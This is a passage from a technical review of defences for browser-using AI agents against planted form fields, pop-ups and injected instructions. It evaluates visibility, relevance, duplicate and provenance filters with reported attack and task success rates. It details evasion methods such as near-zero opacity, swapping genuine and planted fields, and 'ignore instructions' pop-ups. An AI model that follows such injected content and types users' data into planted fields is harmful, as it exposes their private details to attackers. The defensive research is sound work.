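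Several studies cover related attacks on newer systems. The closest in aim is *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), in which Wu, Hong and colleagues used visible pop-ups and forms. In one example, a customer survey announces a prize draw and then asks for a bank card number. They tested five agent programs, including SeeAct, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of cases on average, and in more than 80% with some approaches, such as posing as a trusted organisation. The average includes attempts to make the agent download files or grant permissions, so it isn't a rate for stolen data alone, but it is far above the 16% that Liao and colleagues obtained with faint text. When nobody is watching the screen, the attacker doesn't need to hide the field, and a visible request can change what the agent plans to type.

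Attackers can also use software to search for effective wording. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a hypothetical malicious browser extension that adds text to every login page to make the agent send the username and password to an outsider. The text was optimised on copies of eight real login pages and then tried on eleven others. This method matters for interpreting Saban's zero success rates, because he wrote his attacks by hand and argues that optimised wording accounts for most of the high success rates in the literature. A simple automatic search he tried also failed in 100 runs, but he allowed it only five attempts for each combination of task and attack.

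Two studies apply to agents that see only the screen. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) adds decoy icons but no instructions to screenshots, and shows cases in which the agent clicks outside the right target, including one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a Windows program. So a plausible-looking decoy can still draw a current model to the wrong element. Mirror injection relies on the same weakness, but here the decoys are visible and the agent doesn't read markup.

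In the other study, *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), a compromised browser extension waits until the agent has taken its screenshot and then puts a transparent layer over the page. The agent clicks where the screenshot showed the "Place Order" button, the layer catches the click, and the form goes to the attacker. This worked in all 15 trials of each task. The agent's choice was correct for the page in the screenshot, so a better model would not have helped.

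*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result for the agents closest to SeeAct. The attacker can only post text, such as a product review, but writes it to imitate the format in which the agent's software lists the page's elements. The model mistakes part of the review for a genuine entry and clicks on an element the attacker chose. The imitation doesn't need to be exact, because a language model, unlike a conventional program, tolerates small errors in the format. On web page data, the attack succeeded in 33.3% to 100% of attempts across six models, and the paper demonstrates it on three browser agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome.

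They also compared forged data with ordinary injected instructions on agents protected by recent defences. The instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while the forged data succeeded in up to 50%. A planted field is closer to forged data, because its label looks like part of the form and the agent keeps doing what the user asked. Low success rates for injected instructions are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe from planted fields.

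Choi and colleagues showed that clicks can be misdirected, but they did not test typing. If the same trick can redirect typing, people who post reviews would have another way to get a user's details into a public comment box, without needing to persuade the agent.

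## Remove fields that the user cannot see

The user can't see the second "recipient name" field on the checkout page and has no reason to want anything typed into it. The most obvious filter therefore removes every hidden field before the agent chooses one. But this filter needs a definition of "hidden", and common browser tools differ on whether a field with an opacity of 0, which EIA relies on, counts as hidden.

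### Six ways to hide a field

The style display:none removes an element's box, so the browser lays out the page as if the element were absent. With visibility:hidden, the browser keeps the element's space but draws nothing in it. Zero opacity also keeps the space, and the transparent element still accepts clicks and typing. A field can also be invisible because it has no width or height, sits off screen, or lies under another element.

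Opacity carries over from the elements that contain a field. What the user sees depends on the product

> α_eff = α_field × α_parent × α_grandparent × …

and so on up to the top of the page. A browser test from WebKit, the engine behind Safari, puts a box with an opacity of 0.5 inside one with an opacity of 0, and the inner box should not show. Its own opacity is still 0.5, so a filter that reads only the field's own style would keep it.

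All these methods leave the field in the DOM. They differ in what else they affect:

| How the field is hidden | In the accessibility tree? | In the screenshot? | Visible according to Playwright? | Visible according to checkVisibility with its opacity and visibility options on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| display:none | No | No | No | No |
| visibility:hidden | No | No | No | No |
| Opacity 0 on the field | Normally | No | Yes | No |
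| Opacity 0 on a parent | Normally | No | Yes | No |
| Zero width and height | Often | Normally not | No | Yes |
| Placed off-screen | Yes | Not unless the page scrolls to it | Yes | Yes |
| Covered by another element | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

An agent that reads the accessibility tree is thus already safe from fields hidden in the first two ways, but not from EIA's transparent fields. According to Chromium's *Offscreen, Invisible and Size*, the browser's accessibility code also marks elements with zero opacity as invisible, but the mark only helps if the agent's software reads it.

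### What the tools test

Playwright is a widely used library for controlling a browser from a program. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* defines an element as visible if its box is not empty and its style is not visibility:hidden, and explicitly counts elements with zero opacity as visible. Puppeteer is a similar library, and its *ElementHandle.isVisible() method* gives nearly the same definition but doesn't mention opacity. These definitions suit people who test websites, because a transparent button still works when clicked. They would also explain how an agent with a rule to keep only visible elements can still give its model a transparent field.

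The library's checks before typing don't help either. Its fill() command waits until a field is enabled, editable and visible in this sense. Unlike click(), it doesn't check whether something else covers the field. It therefore types a name into a transparent field, or into one underneath a picture, without raising an error.

Other tools define visibility differently, so functions named isVisible can return different results for the same element. Unpoly's *up.element.isVisible(element)* counts even a visibility:hidden element as visible, because it takes up space. Coherent Labs' *element.isVisible* excludes transparent, off-screen and zero-size elements.

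Browsers have a built-in function, checkVisibility. By default, it returns false only if the element has no box or a style setting makes the browser skip drawing that part of the page (*checkVisibility method*, pub.dev). The caller has to request the opacity test. *Intent to Ship* (Levin, 2023) gives the current names of the relevant options as opacityProperty and visibilityProperty. The draft specification quoted in the Japanese article *DOMDOMタイムス#1* also applies the opacity test to the element's ancestors, so it catches a transparent parent. Without opacityProperty, the function reports EIA's field as visible.

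Even with every option on, checkVisibility ignores size, as Arhar confirmed in the discussion of the specification. Atkins (2022) explained that an element of zero size can still show an outline or a shadow. The function also ignores transparency that a developer sets through CSS filters. The discussion in CSS Working Group's *[cssom-view] checkVisibility and filter:opacity(0)* ended with a decision to leave it that way. This is hard to fix because, as a later comment by karip, in *[cssom-view] checkVisibility and filter:opacity(0)*, shows, a second filter can make the element visible again, and the browser would have to examine the resulting pixels to find out, which can take a lot of computation.

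A stricter browser function, the second version of IntersectionObserver, can make the opposite error and treat visible elements as hidden. It reports an element as visible only when the browser can guarantee that it is. In a test hosted on Searchfox, it reports an element as not visible when a parent's opacity drops from 1 to 0.99. A filter built on this function would discard a whole form because of a fade too slight for anyone to notice.

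Agents inherit these differences. In Docs.rs' *browsing 0.1.4*, a small automation library, the step that skips hidden elements tests only for display:none and visibility:hidden. The popular open-source agent browser-use collects more. The code in Glama's *enhanced snapshot* records each element's styles, its box and its place in the browser's paint order, which is enough to detect both transparency and covering. But an agent may collect this data without using it to filter fields, and the code changes between versions. The quickest way to find out what an installed version drops is to give it a test page with one field hidden in each of these ways and read the list it produces.

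### The filter on the checkout page

A reasonable version of the filter combines several tests:

1. Call checkVisibility on each field with the opacity and visibility options on, and remove the field if the answer is false.
2. Multiply the opacity values of the field and its parents, and remove the field if the product is below a chosen limit.
3. Remove the field if it has no width or height, or if no amount of scrolling can bring it onto the screen.
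4. Scroll each remaining field into view and ask the browser which element is on top at several points inside the box. Remove the field if something other than its own label covers it at every point.
5. Remove the label and any hidden text that came with a removed field from everything the model reads.
6. Run the first four tests again on the chosen field immediately before typing.

On the checkout page, the genuine name, address and zip code fields pass. The planted field fails the first test because its opacity is 0, and it would also fail if the attacker had made its parent transparent instead. Removing it returns the list to its original six lines. SeeAct still plans to type Jane Doe into the Recipient name box, and now only one line in the list matches that plan.

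The third test has to distinguish off-screen fields that the user can scroll to from those the user can't. Most long forms continue below the edge of the screen, and Playwright's *Supported click scenarios* describes how the library scrolls to such elements. A field that sits permanently to the left of the page is more suspicious because no scrolling reaches it. The sixth step is needed because a script can change the page after the filter has run.

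Step 5 matters most for browser-use agents, which could follow a hidden instruction even after the field is gone. Deleting the instruction but leaving the field would not be enough either. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six agent setups on altered pages, some of which contained no injected text. Attacks on SeeAct succeeded in 50.00% of the cases without injected text and 49.37% of the cases with it. In one example, a course selection form included a credit card field, which an agent could mistake for part of the task and fill in.

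### Genuine fields that fail the test

Liao and colleagues considered filtering out zero-opacity elements but argued against removing them all, because many legitimate elements start out transparent so that the page can fade them in, and removing those could break the site's normal flow. They didn't measure how often this would happen.

Fields that fade in are easier to handle. If the filter runs again a moment later, the field will have appeared and will pass. A planted field could fade in too, but then the user would be able to see it.

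Other genuine fields are permanently transparent. Default browser checkboxes are awkward to restyle, so developers often make the real checkbox transparent and draw a better-looking one in the same place. Similarly, upload boxes often have a transparent file input stretched over a drawn rectangle. If the filter removes the checkbox for a shop's terms and conditions, the agent can't place the order.

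Applying the opacity tests only to elements that accept text would avoid most of this damage, since nobody can type a name or a card number into a checkbox. File inputs need more care if the agent handles private documents, because a planted one could collect a passport scan. Some legitimate text fields will still fail the tests. For example, a page that asks for a six-digit login code may draw six boxes and put one transparent text input over them. The filter could let such a field through if the user or the agent's operator has approved it for that site, though an attacker could exploit any such approval.

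Many sites add an invisible field to their forms to catch spam programs. They reject any submission that fills it in. Removing hidden fields prevents an agent from filling in this one by mistake, so the filter should also make ordinary tasks on those sites more reliable.

### Planted fields that pass

A rule that removes only elements with an opacity of exactly 0 is trivial to defeat, because a field with an opacity of 0.001 is just as invisible and passes. The faint variant of EIA, which has an opacity of 0.2, also passes, and it was the only variant that obtained a user's whole request.

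This is why the second test has a limit. With a limit of 0.3, the filter would remove the faint variant. It would also remove a field with an opacity of 0.5 inside a parent with an opacity of 0.4, since the product is 0.2. An attacker would have to make the field more conspicuous, which only helps if someone is looking at the page. With a much higher limit, the filter would start to remove genuine fields that a site has dimmed, and nobody has established the best value.

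A field can have an opacity of 1 and still be invisible to a person. For example, it can be a white box with white text and no border on a white page, or a CSS filter can make it transparent without changing its opacity value. The test for covering can also miss hidden fields, because the browser reports which element would receive a click. If a picture lets clicks through, it can hide a field completely while the browser still reports the field as the element on top.

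A more complete definition would compare pixels. Write h₋f for the page with field *f* switched to visibility:hidden, which keeps the layout unchanged. Then, with φ again standing for the browser's rendering,

> *f* is visible if φ(h₋f) differs noticeably from φ(h)

This single test covers matching colours, filters and overlays. It needs an extra screenshot for each field, which is practical on a checkout form with ten fields but less so on a page with hundreds. The test would still reject the transparent checkbox and the login code input, because both are invisible. Better measurement can't prevent these errors, because honest developers and attackers use the same technique.

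An attacker who knows about the filter could also swap the two fields. The script makes the genuine name field transparent and puts a fully visible copy in its place. The page looks the same, but the filter now removes the genuine field and keeps the planted one. The script can then copy the name into the genuine field so that the order goes through. As with other planted fields, the main advantage over an ordinary script would be access to card numbers that the shop collects in a protected frame.

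### The closest measurement

An experiment in *Harness Matters* comes closest to testing such a filter, although the filter selected elements by their relevance to the task, not by whether the user could see them. Wu and colleagues studied what they call the harness, the software that connects a language model to the browser. One of their agents, Agent-E, doesn't pass the whole page to its planner. A tool first extracts the text and elements that seem relevant to the task, and a language model then reads the extract and can flag suspicious content.

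Each stage of an agent's work has a score, which is the share of attacks reaching that stage that ended there, counting only tasks the agent was able to do. For attacks placed in web pages, the stage at which the agent reads the page scored 78.99% in Agent-E and between 9.96% and 18.93% in the other five setups. The agents differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the extraction caused the higher score.

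Wu and colleagues changed Agent-E to expose all page elements to the model and tested it with GPT-4o on 100 sampled attack tasks. The score for the page-reading stage fell from 56.94% to 50.70%. They suggest that the longer input diluted the model's attention and made suspicious content harder to notice.

The effect is small for a sample of this size. The two percentages fit 41 of 72 tasks and 36 of 71, a difference of five tasks. If we treat them as independent samples, they are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 23 percentage points to a harm of about 10. The score also covers only the page-reading stage. An attack that gets past this stage may still fail when the agent plans its next action, so the fall of 6.24 points doesn't measure how many more attacks succeeded.

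The sample came from a benchmark whose attacks include visible and invisible forms, instructions in aria-labels, and extra fields before or after the genuine ones, along with pop-ups, adverts, misleading links and pre-ticked options. Some attacks are meant to obtain private information, and others to trigger a download or gain a permission such as camera access. The paper doesn't break the result down by attack type, so it's unclear whether the five tasks involved input fields.

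The benchmark's list of methods also omits mirror injection. The fields in its published examples collect information the task doesn't need, such as a card number in a product survey. A relevance filter could drop them for that reason, but the same reason doesn't apply to a second "recipient name" field.

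## Remove fields that the task does not need

A relevance filter compares the page with the user's request and keeps only the parts that the agent seems to need. Mind2Web's ranker filters candidate elements, mainly to shorten the list. Kerboua and colleagues built FocusAgent, which filters the accessibility tree, and they also tested this filtering as a defence.

### Three ways to judge relevance

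The simplest method is keyword matching, which scores a piece of the page by the words it shares with the request. A second method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that "surname" and "last name" have similar numbers. The third method is to show the page to a small language model and ask which lines matter.

Kerboua and colleagues compared all three on 330 WorkArena tasks, office jobs such as ordering a laptop or sorting a list. The keyword and embedding methods split the accessibility tree into pieces of 200 or 400 tokens and kept up to ten that best matched the request and the agent's previous actions. GPT-4.1 then chose the action. The embedding rows below show results for the better of the two embedding models.

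| What the agent received | Tasks completed | Text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | 53.6% | 0% |
| Keyword matches, 200-token pieces | 45.8% | 56% |
| Keyword matches, 400-token pieces | 53.3% | 32% |
| Embedding matches, 200-token pieces | 44.8% | 54% |
| Embedding matches, 400-token pieces | 53.0% | 30% |
| Lines chosen by GPT-5-mini | 53.2% | 61% |
| Lines chosen by Qwen3-8B | 43.9% | 60% |

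The standard errors are nearly 3 points, so the four results around 53% are effectively equal. GPT-5-mini reached that level while removing about twice as much text as the other two filters that reached it. Kerboua and colleagues suggest that filters based on keywords and embeddings remove parts of the page that a task needs but the request never mentions. For example, a request to send a game to Jane Doe doesn't contain the words "Continue to payment". Qwen3-8B's result shows that a weak model can make the same kind of mistake.

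### How FocusAgent shortens a page

At each step, software numbers the lines of the accessibility tree and gives them to the small model along with the user's goal. The model reasons briefly and returns ranges of line numbers, such as 57 to 77. Software then deletes all lines outside those ranges and leaves a placeholder recording how many it removed. The main model receives only this shortened tree.

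The small model is instructed to keep a line whenever it is unsure. With a stricter instruction to discard irrelevant lines without hesitation, success on a set of forum tasks was 47.8% rather than 52.6%, but the standard errors were 4.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The lenient instruction makes sense for completing tasks, but it also makes the model more likely to keep any planted field it is unsure about.

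Kerboua and colleagues also tried keeping the identifier and role of each removed line. Task success was 53.9%, the highest in that comparison, but this version would be a poor choice for security because a planted field would lose its label and the agent could still type into it.

Filtering slows the agent and can lower task success even when nobody attacks. On 381 WebArena tasks, with GPT-4.1-mini choosing the lines, task success fell from 36.5% to 32.3% for GPT-4.1 and from 44.6% to 39.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With GPT-5-mini choosing them, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 39.6% of tasks, slightly more than without a filter. The extra model call raised the average time per step from 2.5 to 10.1 seconds, which adds almost two minutes to a 15-step task. Input tokens cost less overall because the expensive model received less text.

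A relevance filter can remove genuine content that the task needs, including form controls. In one failed task, the agent had to choose the colour and storage of an iPad mini, but the filter had removed the button that opens those options, so the agent scrolled until it ran out of steps. In others, the filter dropped chart values that the page held only in alternative text or aria-labels.

### The test with banners, pop-ups and changed goals

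The security test used 114 tasks on WebArena's imitation of the forum site Reddit. The banner attack hid instructions in an image and its alternative text. The pop-up attack put a window over the page, with instructions that appeared in the accessibility tree but not on the screen. Both attacks used instructions to visit another web address, and an attack succeeded if the agent tried to go there.

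Kerboua and colleagues worried that such instructions were easy to spot because they had little to do with the task. They therefore added a third attack, in which a banner replaced the user's goal with a similar one built from the same template. For example, a request to upvote the newest post in one forum might become a request to do so in another.

They compared four agents. The first had no defence. The second had a guard, a separate model that looked for attacks and stopped the task if it found one. The third saw the whole tree but had a prompt warning it about attacks. The fourth combined a warning with the filter, using GPT-4.1-mini to select the lines. The table shows attack success, then task success, with GPT-4.1 as the main model.

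| Attack | No defence | Guard | Warning only | Warning and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 51.8% | – / 46.5% | – / 50.9% | – / 51.8% |
| Banner | 32.4% / 34.8% | 0% / 0% | 32.1% / 39.2% | 0.9% / 42.1% |
| Pop-up | 90.4% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 73.4% / 0.8% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Changed goal | 66.4% / 5.3% | 0% / 0% | 44.7% / 33.6% | 0.9% / 47.4% |

The guard caught every attack but ended the task each time. It also lowered task success by about five percentage points when there was no attack. The filter let the agent continue, and under the changed-goal attack the filtered agent completed 47.4% of tasks, compared with 51.8% on clean pages. The 0.9% rates each correspond to one success in 114, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

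When the attack used a pop-up, the filter removed it from the text, including its close button, because the button's label carried the injected instruction. This kept the agent safe, but the pop-up stayed open on the page and blocked everything beneath it, so the agent could complete only 2.0% of tasks. Kerboua and colleagues suggest removing the instruction from the button but keeping the button. Removing an invisible planted field that covers nothing doesn't cause this problem, because the agent can use the rest of the form without it.

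The few banner attacks that succeeded did so mostly on nearly empty pages. When the agent opened a broken link or a single image, the injected text made up most of the remaining content.

### How much the warning contributed

With GPT-4.1, the warning alone did almost nothing against banners (32.4% to 32.1%) and only a little against pop-ups (90.4% to 73.4%), so most of the protection came from adding the filter. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the warning alone reduced both kinds of attack to zero, from 10.5% for banners and 81.6% for pop-ups, while the version with the filter still let through 2.6% and 0.9%. Under pop-ups, the Claude agent with only the warning also completed 20.2% of tasks, compared with 1.8% for the one with the filter, presumably because without the filter it could sometimes see how to close the window.

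These comparisons don't fully establish whether the small model dropped the banners because the task didn't need them or because they looked like attacks. The only filtered agent tested also had a warning, which appears to have been part of the small model's own prompt. The reason matters for planted fields because a label that reads like ordinary guidance looks much less suspicious to a model.

### Why a mirrored field passes

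No published study appears to have measured how many planted fields a relevance filter or candidate ranker removes. FocusAgent tested attacks that placed instructions in banners and pop-ups, but none that added a second copy of a field. The argument below is therefore based on how these filters work.

On the checkout page, FocusAgent's small model would receive something like this:

```
41  heading 'Delivery'
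42  textbox '[label marking this as the place for the name]'
43  textbox 'Recipient name'
44  textbox 'Street address'
45  textbox 'Zip code'
46  button 'Continue to payment'
```

Line 42 is the mirrored field. Its aria-label has replaced the copied name, so only the attacker's wording appears. For the task of having a game sent to Jane Doe, the sensible answer is to keep lines 41 to 46, which include the planted field.

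For a filter that gives each element a score, the argument can be made exact. Write r(x, T) for the relevance of element x to the task T, and suppose the filter keeps every element that scores at least τ. Let g be the genuine field and c the copy. If

> r(c, T) ≥ r(g, T)

then any τ low enough to keep g also keeps c. Keeping a fixed number of top elements, as Mind2Web's ranker does, has the same result apart from ties. A mirrored field will often meet this condition, because its added label names the data that the task requires.

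A filter strict enough to keep only one name field may well keep the planted one, because line 42 is explicitly described as the place for the name, while line 43 has only a short label. The agent would then have no genuine name field to choose, so the filter would make the attack more reliable.

The position of the planted field makes filtering harder for methods that work on pieces of text. EIA was most effective with the planted field just above the genuine one. Two neighbouring lines will usually fall into the same piece of 200 or 400 tokens, so keyword and embedding filters keep both or remove both.

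This is consistent with the changed-goal test, where the filter removed text that closely resembled the task but that the agent did not need. The small model had the user's real goal in its prompt and could recognise a rival goal as unnecessary. When a page has two name fields, the agent does need one of them, and the user's goal doesn't indicate which is genuine.

EIA's results put a rough upper limit on how much a ranker helps. With GPT-4V, placing the mirrored field just above the genuine one succeeded in 70% of steps, so the mirrored field must have been on SeeAct's list in those steps. If the ranker was running as in SeeAct's standard design, it removed the field in at most 30% of steps.

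Relevance filters should work better against planted fields for information the task does not need, such as the user's whole request. But if the agent also reads screenshots, removing a line from the text leaves the faint version of EIA's alert in the image, and it can still change what the agent plans to type.

### Looking for two fields with one purpose

Duplicate detection compares the fields with one another instead of with the task. For example, it is unusual for a delivery form to have two boxes for the recipient's name, regardless of which one is genuine.

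In *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), software first looks for elements that share an identifying attribute, such as a name or id, and extracts every form. A language model then examines each suspicious part in the context of the page. Among other things, it checks whether another element has the same identifier and whether something on the page already serves the same purpose.

The shared-identifier test takes little computation and should rarely raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues found no duplicate elements on their 1,252 clean pages and about 1,000 on the 2,542 pages altered by EIA. But an attacker can avoid the test by giving the copy a new name and id, which the user never sees. The check for a shared purpose is harder to evade, and it depends on the model's judgement.

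WebSentinel's accuracy was 0.12 higher than the best alternative tested. This figure covers pop-ups, comments and altered pixels as well as planted fields, so it isn't a detection rate for mirrored fields.

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard system that includes a second detector, built specifically for EIA. When SeeAct is about to enter user data, one language model extracts the input fields from SeeAct's list. Another picks the field that fits the planned action and has the shortest instruction and the fewest warnings. If SeeAct chose a different field, the detector reports the action as unsafe. On the checkout page, the detector would pick the plain "recipient name" field and block typing into the copy.

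Luo and colleagues tested the whole system on 100 attacks that had succeeded against SeeAct. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main model, 6% of the attacks on action grounding still worked, compared with 40% when the same model judged the action without the system. For attacks on action generation, the rate was 28% with or without the system. The system also wrongly blocked about 4 of 30 actions on clean pages, or 7 of 30 with GPT-4o. Because the sample is small, the true rate behind the 4 errors could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

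This is the most direct evidence that comparing rival fields can help, but selecting the field with the shortest instruction is a fragile rule. An attacker could leave the instruction off the copy and rely on the agent's tendency to take the first match. A hostile script could also add a long instruction to the genuine field so that the detector selects the planted one. The rule would also put sites that write careful labels for blind users at a disadvantage.

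*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* has the agent refuse both fields instead of trying to pick the genuine one. It adds a few worked examples to the agent's prompt, in which the agent looks for risky elements before choosing what to do. With GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of mirror injection from 42.7% to 3.5%, while the share of correct steps on clean pages fell from 87.7% to 84.8%. The examples showed the same kind of attack as the test, so the result may not carry over to copies with different labels. Because the agent refuses both fields, anyone who can plant a duplicate can stop the order.

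### Pages that repeat a field honestly

A detector that blocks every field with a repeated purpose would make many legitimate pages unusable. Many checkout pages ask for both a billing and a delivery address, each with a name, street and zip code. Sign-up forms often ask for an email address or a password twice. A shop may also have a newsletter box that asks for the same email address as the order form.

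WebSentinel's clean pages contained no duplicate elements, so we can't use them to estimate how often its shared-identifier test would go wrong on such sites. The 76 pages from Mind2Web had about 200 forms, but we can't tell from that count how many had two fields for the same information.

A more careful detector would define a field's purpose by its section of the form as well as its type of data. It would then treat a billing name and a delivery name as different, but not two names under "Delivery". The detector would also have to recognise confirmation fields, which are supposed to receive the same value as another field. An attacker could imitate these exceptions. For example, a planted field labelled as a billing name would look legitimate, and an agent told that the billing and delivery names were the same might fill in both.

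Duplicate detection probably works best alongside the visibility tests, though this combination also appears to be untested. If two fields in the same section have the same purpose and the user can see only one, the filter can remove the hidden one fairly safely. The filter could keep a transparent input with no visible counterpart, as in some login code boxes, if the task needs it. On the checkout page, this rule would remove EIA's copy and keep the genuine name field. It would still fail if a script hid the genuine field and showed the copy in its place, and it couldn't choose between two visible fields with the same purpose.

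## Remove or lock fields according to who wrote them

A filter that tests visibility, relevance or duplication can't identify which of two visible name fields under "Delivery" is planted. Knowing who wrote each field would identify it, because the shop's developer wrote only the genuine one. Filters based on provenance label each part of a page by its author, then remove or lock the parts that outsiders wrote.

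The DOM doesn't record who wrote each element. A customer's review and the shop's order button come from the same server and sit in the same tree. Two systems published in July 2026 supply the missing authorship labels. Prismata uses language models to infer each element's author from the page's structure, and also locks whatever the task doesn't need. Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) normally gets its labels from the site's owner and hides everything the owner can't vouch for.

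### The path from the page's root to a field

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a shop page where a malicious customer uses a review to tell the agent to post the user's card details as a reply. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the reply box, because it is a normal feature of the site.

A language model could read the page and decide which buttons and fields the agent may use, but the review could mislead that model too. Villa and colleagues' answer is to show the model only a narrow strip of the page at a time. Because the DOM is a tree, exactly one chain of elements leads from its root to any given field. They call this chain the critical path. Suppose the checkout page also shows reviews of the game below the delivery form:

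```
page
  main
    form [label: Delivery]
      input recipient name
      input street address
      button Continue to payment
    section [label: Customer reviews]
      review
        text written by a customer
        button Reply
  footer
    link Account settings
```

The critical path to the recipient name field is page, main, form, input. The reviews are not on it.

In what Villa and colleagues call the action gate, a language model checks each button, link and field to decide whether the user's task needs it. For each element, the model receives only the task and the element's critical path, which includes the element's own text.

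A separate check identifies who wrote each element. It starts at the root and moves down, and at each level the model receives only the current element and those above it. The possible authors are the site's developer, a user, a hosted party (such as a marketplace seller) and an external source (such as an advertiser). Once the model labels an element, the label is fixed, and nothing inside the element can be more trusted than it is. If an element's class name or accessibility label (such as "Customer reviews") indicates that it contains outside content, everything inside it gets the same author label without further checks. The method borrows from Biba's 1977 model of computer security, which keeps less trusted information from influencing more trusted information.

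Another model, which receives the task but no page content, selects the kinds of author whose content the task needs. Ordering a named game doesn't require reviews, so Prismata can remove them. If the user asks for the best-reviewed game, Prismata keeps the reviews but makes them read-only.

Each element *e* thus gets one permission from the action gate and another from the top-down labelling. The lower one applies:

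> cap(*e*, task) = min(cap_gate(*e*, task), cap_biba(*e*, task))

Ordinary code enforces the result. It deletes forbidden elements from the accessibility tree that the agent reads, and removes the identifiers the agent would need to act on read-only elements. It also checks every action the agent returns, so if a review leads the agent to try to click a locked button, the code rejects the click. Prismata repeats the process after each action because the page may have changed.

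### Three cases on the checkout page

How well this works depends on where the attacker's text sits relative to the element the attacker wants the agent to use. Villa and colleagues distinguish three cases.

In Case 1, the hostile text is not on the path to the element it tells the agent to use. A review might tell the agent to change the user's password through the "Account settings" link. The path to that link doesn't pass through the reviews, so the action gate receives the same input as it would without the hostile review. Ordering a game doesn't require account settings, so Prismata disables the link.

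In Case 2, the text is on the path but a cue comes before it. Suppose the site stores the reviewer's display name in an attribute of the box around the "Reply" button. The reviewer can put an instruction in that name, and the action gate will read it when it assesses the button. But the label "Customer reviews" comes earlier on the path, so the top-down labelling has already marked the whole section as user content. The lower permission therefore applies even if the name misleads the gate.

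Case 3 is the same page without the cue. The developer has given the containers meaningless class names and no labels, so the model gets no warning before it reaches the display name. Both checks now have the attacker's text in their input. Their results may still be correct, but Prismata no longer guarantees that the text can't mislead the model. Any error stays inside the box containing the display name, because the path to the delivery form doesn't include that box.

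Case 2 can also cover a planted field. If the site's sanitization lets a reviewer post an input element, it inherits the user label from the review section, and the agent can't type into it even if its aria-label closely matches the task. None of the filters in the previous sections could remove a visible field based on who wrote it.

### How rare the unprotected paths are

Villa and colleagues measured how often each case occurs on real pages. They took one page from each of 2,832 popular domains in a public web crawl and another 2,832 pages from Mind2Web. A language model marked the elements written by users, hosted parties or external sources. A second language model looked for the point on each path where a cue first appeared. This produced 90,408 untrusted paths.

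| Untrusted paths | Number | Share of all untrusted paths | Share of those leading to a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90,408 | 100% | – |
| Lead to something clickable or fillable | 1,086 | 1.2% | 100% |
| … with no earlier cue | 94 | 0.10% | 8.7% |
| … with no earlier cue, and not a link | 15 | 0.017% | 1.4% |

The 94 paths in the third row are Case 3. Villa and colleagues emphasise that these are only 0.10% of the 90,408 paths, but most of those paths lead only to text, such as the body of a review, which nobody can click or type into. Including them makes the remaining risk look tiny without showing that the cues work. Villa and colleagues also report that cues were missing in 8.7% of the paths where they matter.

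If each of the 94 paths were on a different page, 1.7% of the 5,664 pages would be exposed. An agent that visits pages at random would rarely encounter an exposed page, but an attacker can search for a site where the cue is missing and post there.

Villa and colleagues set aside 79 of the 94 because they are links, leaving 15 buttons, inputs and other controls. By convention, following a link within a site only fetches a page and changes nothing, so the attacker gains little from the click. The reduction from 94 to 15 therefore depends on sites following that convention.

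The study gives limited evidence about planted fields because it counted form controls as fillable only if they were not hidden, and it treated everything the first model didn't flag as the developer's own work. A more fundamental limit is that it measured where outside content normally sits. A hostile script can put a field anywhere, so how often such arrangements occur on ordinary pages doesn't show how often an attacker could create one.

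### Prismata against pop-ups

The main attack test used pop-ups on WebArena's imitation websites, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent's model. Some pop-ups offered a shortcut to the user's goal, some claimed that the task was already complete, and some told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the injected content.

| Attack | Attack success without Prismata | With Prismata | Task success without Prismata | With Prismata |
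|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Mean of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

Without an attack, Prismata lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Under attack, the agent did far better with Prismata than without it, because Prismata hid the pop-up and the agent could continue with the task.

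None of this measures protection against planted fields. A pop-up is a new block of content that the task doesn't need, and the researchers placed it only where a user or an outside company could realistically have put it. A second "recipient name" field would be part of a form the task does need, in a place where users and outside companies couldn't realistically add content. Versions of the three attacks adapted to Prismata also failed, but that test covered only 20 tasks and again used pop-ups. Villa and colleagues also tested Prismata on WASP, a benchmark that hides instructions in posts on imitation websites. The attack succeeded in only 1 of 21 attempts on the unprotected agent, so the test could show almost no improvement from Prismata.

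The labels were fairly accurate. A security expert labelled 20 pages by hand, taking about an hour for each. Villa and colleagues then compared the elements that passed the filter under the expert's labels with those that passed under the labels of six models. For every model, more than 93% of the elements that passed also passed under the expert's labels. GPT-5.4-nano reached 98.69%, but it kept only 82.69% of the elements the expert wanted to keep. These averages come from unattacked pages. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrongly admitted field is enough for an attacker, so the averages can be high despite a serious error.

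Running 20 tasks cost $1.62 with Prismata and $1.11 without it, an increase of 47%. Websites reuse the same layout on many pages, so Prismata can store labels and reapply them, which avoided a further $2.92. An agent that keeps moving to unfamiliar sites would save less. Total model request time rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds, although some requests run at the same time.

### Hiding what the owner can't vouch for

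Prismata leaves some outside content in view when the task requires it. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) object that this content can still influence the agent's decisions, even if the agent can't click on it. For instance, a hostile review could steer the choice of game. Villa and colleagues accept this limit and regard fake reviews as a problem for the shop to police.

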